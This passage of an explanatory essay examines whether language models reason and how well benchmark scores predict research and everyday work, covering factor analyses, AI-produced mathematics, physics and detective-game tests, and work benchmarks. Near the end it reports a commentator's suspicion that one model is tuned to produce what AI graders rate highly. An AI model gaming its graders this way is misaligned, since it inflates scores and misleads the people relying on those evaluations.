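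Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found something close to variables in Llama3-70B. Early layers turn words into abstract roles, such as "the one that repeats". Middle layers predict the next role, and late layers look up the word that fills it. This result makes it hard to maintain as a general claim that transformers don't bind values to variables. Gottlieb and colleagues cite research making that claim, which would count against rule-based inference in models.

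Most of this work covers short problems in small or older models. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they published the successes. These studies show that models sometimes follow general procedures, but not how often GPT-6.2 Astra does so in a law exam. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also don't show outsiders the full chains of thought of their leading models.

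### Where evidence stops

Experiments can show whether a particular network solves a particular kind of problem with a rule or a shortcut. Researchers change the nouns, reverse the associations or swap a feature, and see whether the answer changes as the rule requires. Experiments can also show whether the written steps affect the answer. Both results can differ between tasks for the same model, so "does it reason?" may have no single answer even when everyone agrees on the definition of reasoning.

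Experiments cannot decide how many mistakes a reasoner may make, or whether recognising a similar case is enough to count as reasoning. If a reasoner must never let the content of an argument affect its logic, most people fail. On Buckner's account, a lioness that recognises a similar case makes an inference. But if recognition is only association, as Gottlieb and colleagues' distinction suggests, a model could do the same thing and not count as reasoning.

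Interpretability also raises the question of whether an inference belongs to the model or only to one of its parts. Gottlieb and colleagues point out that your visual system makes inferences when it works out how far away a chair is, but nobody says you made them. A critic could likewise say that, in the journal citation example, some part of Claude 3.5 Haiku added 59 and 36 but the model itself inferred nothing. Finding more circuits wouldn't answer this objection, because the critic already accepts that the circuits exist.

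Boghossian's condition, that a reasoner takes its premises to support its conclusion, is the hardest to test because researchers haven't agreed on what would show that a system meets it. The claim that a model only matches patterns implies that it will get the plumbing cellist problem wrong, but the claim that it solves the problem without meeting this condition doesn't predict any of its answers.

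## What exam scores predict about research and ordinary work

Laboratories and employers need to know whether a language model that does well on exams will also do well on their own problems. They can use a model without settling whether it infers anything in Boghossian's sense. Testers call the degree to which a score predicts performance on other tasks its predictive validity. A model's score on one exam might predict its scores on other exams well, its research less well and its office work badly.

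### Why one number sums up most benchmarks

The psychologist Charles Spearman proposed a general factor in human intelligence in 1904 because people's scores on different tests were correlated. Language models' scores on different benchmarks are also correlated. The research group Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means the same order and 0 means unrelated orders. The correlation was only slightly higher between benchmarks in the same category (0.79) than between benchmarks in different categories (0.68).

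You can then ask how much of the variation a single score per model would reproduce. If $m$ benchmarks all correlate with one another at $r$, the largest component accounts for a share of

$$\frac{1+(m-1)\,r}{m}$$

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analyzes July 2026 benchmark scores from Artificial Analysis, whose leaderboard includes Humanity's Last Exam. The scores cover 12 benchmarks and 96 configurations, each of which is one model at one setting. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, and the first principal component accounted for 79% of the variation across configurations. That share would be about 8% if the benchmarks were unrelated and 81% if every pair had a correlation of 0.79.

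*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also found a single factor, which explained 75% of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, a single factor explained 90% of the variance among 19 models on five benchmarks. But Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that one factor explained only about half the variance in a larger and more varied collection of tests, so the figure depends a lot on which tests researchers include. Scores on some pairs of tests are barely correlated. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, the correlation between HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, and the knowledge test MMLU-Pro was 0.04.

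A strong general factor also provides no evidence about abilities that every model lacks, because factor analysis works on differences between models. If no model could remember last week's conversation, memory would contribute no differences, and the factor would look just as strong.

### Shared ability or shared investment

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" one, a single underlying ability governs how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" one, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so developers pay to improve each one.

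Developers also train on much the same web text with similar methods, and newer models are better at nearly everything. Epoch AI warns that comparing models released years apart therefore raises the correlations between benchmarks. Similarly, children's shoe sizes and vocabularies correlate across a primary school because both grow with age.

Zhu tried to measure this effect and found that release date alone explained about half of the variation in the first factor. When Zhu removed the part of each benchmark score that release date predicts, the factor's share of the variance that benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The sample is too small to estimate the change precisely, since the 95% interval runs from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33. The correction may also go too far, because it removes real progress in later models.

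Epoch AI found some evidence for the contingent world in a weaker second component, which it nicknamed "Claudiness". Models that scored high on it, mostly Claude models, were good at long tasks with tools but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic had concentrated on coding, and that didn't also make its models great at mathematics. A year later Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. This is consistent with either world, because Anthropic may have invested in mathematics in the meantime.

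A better test would be a task that developers haven't prepared for. The ARC-AGI-3 games came close to this when the first results were published. The general factor predicted those results badly, since models that passed hard exams scored below 1%. Outsiders rarely know which tasks developers have prepared a model for, so they can't easily find more tests like this.

### Problems with no answer key

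A model can't look up the solution to an unsolved problem. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model that it had given about 4,000 problems. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the manuscripts form 372 families of related results that OpenAI judged significant enough to publish. That is about 9% of the number of problems, but it isn't strictly a solve rate, because some families report progress instead of a full solution and OpenAI may have left out minor successes.

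The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, and most came from a single prompt. thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* quotes mathematicians who were stunned by the list. One result is a method for multiplying large square tables of numbers. With the school method, doubling the width of the tables multiplies the work by 8. The best method known before October multiplied it by about 5.2, and the new one multiplies it by at most about 4.8. The new method doesn't yet make computers faster in practice, but people had been working on the problem for decades.

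A score of 9% would be terrible on an exam, but it is remarkable here because human mathematicians had solved none of these problems and because correct solutions can be told from incorrect ones. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with proofs in Lean. Experts have to read the arguments for the others. OpenAI soon withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error and revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*. A tax adviser with the same success rate would be useless, because clients couldn't tell which returns were right.

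The release would be better evidence if OpenAI had also published the problems that the model failed to solve, as the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland has asked it to. Without them, outsiders can't tell which kinds of problem the model fails on, so they can't predict how well it will do on a new one.

Exam scores did little to predict these results. In August, Dana Moshkovitz, a computer scientist who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for more than a decade, suggested to a colleague that AI might solve it one day. Mint reports that he thought she was joking. The solution was in the October release. Exams had also become too easy to be informative. OpenAI turned to open problems after its mathematics benchmarks saturated, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Three models got full marks on the 2026 olympiad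 problems, so their scores can't show how much harder a problem they could solve.

### The Riemann hypothesis

In November, Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean, which is evidence about how models handle very long arguments. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports that two groups of Lean specialists confirmed the proof the next day. So the finished proof contains no invalid steps, however many wrong turns came before it.

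In an account that thezvi quotes, Alpöge says he chose the approach, combining two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting. He says Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, and he was especially struck by its suggestion of how long one chain of transformations should be. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*, they worked together for about six weeks, and Alpöge doesn't yet understand all the arguments. Since Alpöge chose the approach, we can't tell from the proof whether Claude would have found it alone.

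The October release included a weaker version of the hypothesis, which OpenAI's model proved. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating told the Hindustan Times that the proof used many things people had toyed with but hadn't put together. People solve many problems this way, though critics could call it recombining familiar patterns. It also comes close to Stanford HAI's definition of general reasoning, which is solving unfamiliar problems by applying rules and combining evidence.

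### Calculations that arrive already posed

The best measurement of research skill outside mathematics is *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked specialists in theoretical physics for the hardest problems they could think of whose answers were unpublished, easy to check and impossible to guess. They collected 50 problems, and a typical one would take a world expert about a day or less without AI. They kept problems that models could solve, whereas Humanity's Last Exam excluded them.

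GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems with web search, at an average cost of under $3, and 46 without it. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 with and without search. The open models did much worse, with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solving 27 and GLM 5.3 solving 21 when they could search. Each agent had one run, but 50 problems are enough to rule out much lower ability in Astra. A model with a true success rate of 90% would solve 49 or more only about 3% of the time.

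Contributors made many of the problems by changing a calculation they had already published. One problem about black holes asks for the four-dimensional version of a result that the original paper worked out in five dimensions. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 found the paper and used its formulas unchanged, a mistake you'd expect from a system that matches patterns, while Astra adapted them. In several other problems, Chandra and colleagues first marked Astra wrong, then found with the contributors that the original solutions had errors and Astra was right.

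Knowledge played a large part in these results. Several problems need formulas from the research literature, which the models could mostly reproduce without searching. Some contributors had also used AI to solve their own problems, so Chandra and colleagues can't rule out that answers leaked.

The problems also skip the early stages of research. A physicist has to build a theory, find a question worth asking, and turn it into a calculation before there is an answer to check. Chandra and colleagues call their problems "turn-the-crank" research. In their experience, agents aren't good at replacing a problem that proves too hard with an easier one that is just as interesting. When asked to invent problems, agents dwell on details that people find dull. Chandra and colleagues say they can't quantify these impressions.

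Models may already be posing some research questions in mathematics. Several mathematicians suspect that the model, rather than anyone at OpenAI, came up with some of the questions in the October release, because they were so specific or ran against what experts believed. OpenAI didn't answer when Scientific American asked, according to Infobae.

### A detective game against people

Ordinary reasoning often starts with scattered and incomplete evidence. Leelawat and Griffin (2026), in *Watson & Holmes*, tested this kind of reasoning with a board game in which players read about a crime, visit locations one at a time to collect clues, and answer questions such as how the victim died. The publisher doesn't put the cases online, so models probably hadn't seen them. After each location, the player answered all the questions again in free text, and correct answers scored higher the earlier they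 came.

GPT-5 scored 2.10, compared with 1.43 for the average human player and 1.80 for the best one. Leelawat and Griffin estimate that this puts it at about the 98th percentile of people, with an interval from the 86th to the 100th. The estimate is based on only five people, all computer science undergraduates at University College London. GPT-5's lead over them was smaller on longer cases, though even the longest was only about 4,000 words.

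Among models that had taken both tests, scores on the game and on Humanity's Last Exam had a correlation of 0.65. Exam scores therefore account for about 42% of the variance in game scores, which makes the exam a useful but fairly rough predictor.

### Work products and the people who receive them

GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in 2025, tests models on the kind of work people are paid for. Professionals from 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own jobs, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals compared the model's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert in just under half of the comparisons, and by December 2025 OpenAI had reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2. The professionals supply the instructions and files at the start, so, as on an exam, the model doesn't have to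 define the problem itself.

Zhu predicted models' scores on GDPval and three other work-related benchmarks, one about using a computer's command line and two about agents that hold conversations and use tools. Each prediction used the average of the other eleven benchmarks. That average explained 77% of the differences between models, while release date and scale alone explained 46%. Three factors drawn from the benchmarks explained 81%, so the benchmarks contain a little information that a single average leaves out.

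Exams alone would probably predict less well, because the eleven benchmarks always included the other three work-related ones. The 77% also comes from a sample that mixes strong and weak models, and most buyers choose among the strong ones. Zhu's predictions were typically off by 0.474 standard deviations. If a buyer's shortlist varies half as much as the full sample and the errors stay the same size, the average explains only

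$$1-\frac{0.474^2}{0.5^2} \approx 0.10$$

or 10% of the differences. An exam score can help to rule out a weak model and still be nearly useless for choosing between two good ones.

A model can score well on a work benchmark and still disappoint some of its users, as GPT-6.2 Astra did. It scored well above Claude Fable 5.2 on GDPx, one of the newer tests of professional tasks. But thezvi quotes the company Every, whose 30-person team tried Astra on its own coding, writing and design. Every said that nobody who tested Astra switched back to it, that its writing was a step back, and that it stopped too soon on large coding jobs. Other users, mostly people with hard mathematical or scientific problems, were delighted. Some used a different model for conversation and had it pass the difficult parts to Astra. thezvi suspects that Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader rates highly,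 which would raise its scores on tests that use such graders without making its work more useful. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted that the company still had to make the models "nice to work with".

These are opinions from people who chose to comment, so they can't show how common the problem is, but they fit the earlier point that exams can't test whether a model understands an unclear request.

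Models can also struggle with long jobs even when each decision is easy. In 2025 Anthropic let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The model sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, let staff talk it into discounts, told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist, and lost money. Yet a model that passes a business exam would surely say that you shouldn't sell below cost. By the end of that year, newer models with better software had mostly stopped losing money, although people could still persuade them into bad deals.

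Task length alone doesn't explain such failures. In MirrorCode, models program on their own for weeks to rebuild existing software, some of it tens of thousands of lines long. The best model scored 56% as of July 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). A programmer copying existing software can always check the copy against the original, while a shopkeeper has no such reference and has to notice that something is wrong before anyone asks.

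### Abilities that exams leave out

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, which helped to make Humanity's Last Exam, led a group that tried to list everything a generally intelligent system should be able to do. Their 2025 paper, *A Definition of AGI*, defines AGI as AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The group took ten broad abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of human test results. Each ability counts for 10% of the total:

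| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

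Written exams mostly test the first four abilities. GPT-5 scored 36 of the 40 points for those abilities, but only 21 of the 60 for the rest. Someone who judged it by exams alone would have thought it was close to a full score overall.

The total weights each part equally, and different weights would change it. People and models also differ in how much the parts depend on one another. A person who couldn't form new memories would struggle to learn a profession, but GPT-5 scored zero on that ability and still passed professional exams. The individual rows are therefore more informative than the total.

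Some of those rows are out of date. The best models now solve new grid puzzles and games, so they would probably score higher on on-the-spot reasoning. Vision has improved less, and GPT-6 Astra still did far worse than people on questions about everyday photographs and videos.

The zero for storing memories is the most important row for ordinary work. A new employee learns within weeks which client hates phone calls and which supplier delivers late, and still knows it a year later. A model's parameters don't change while people use it, so it can keep such facts only as text that software saves and later adds to its input. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this workaround a "capability contortion". It can work very well over a short period. Astra's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games rose from 62.7% to 98.6% when software preserved its earlier reasoning. Those games last minutes, so the result doesn't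 show that the workaround would work over the years a job lasts.

Exams can't measure this ability because good testing practice prevents models from using it. For example, Ku sent models each law school admission question separately.
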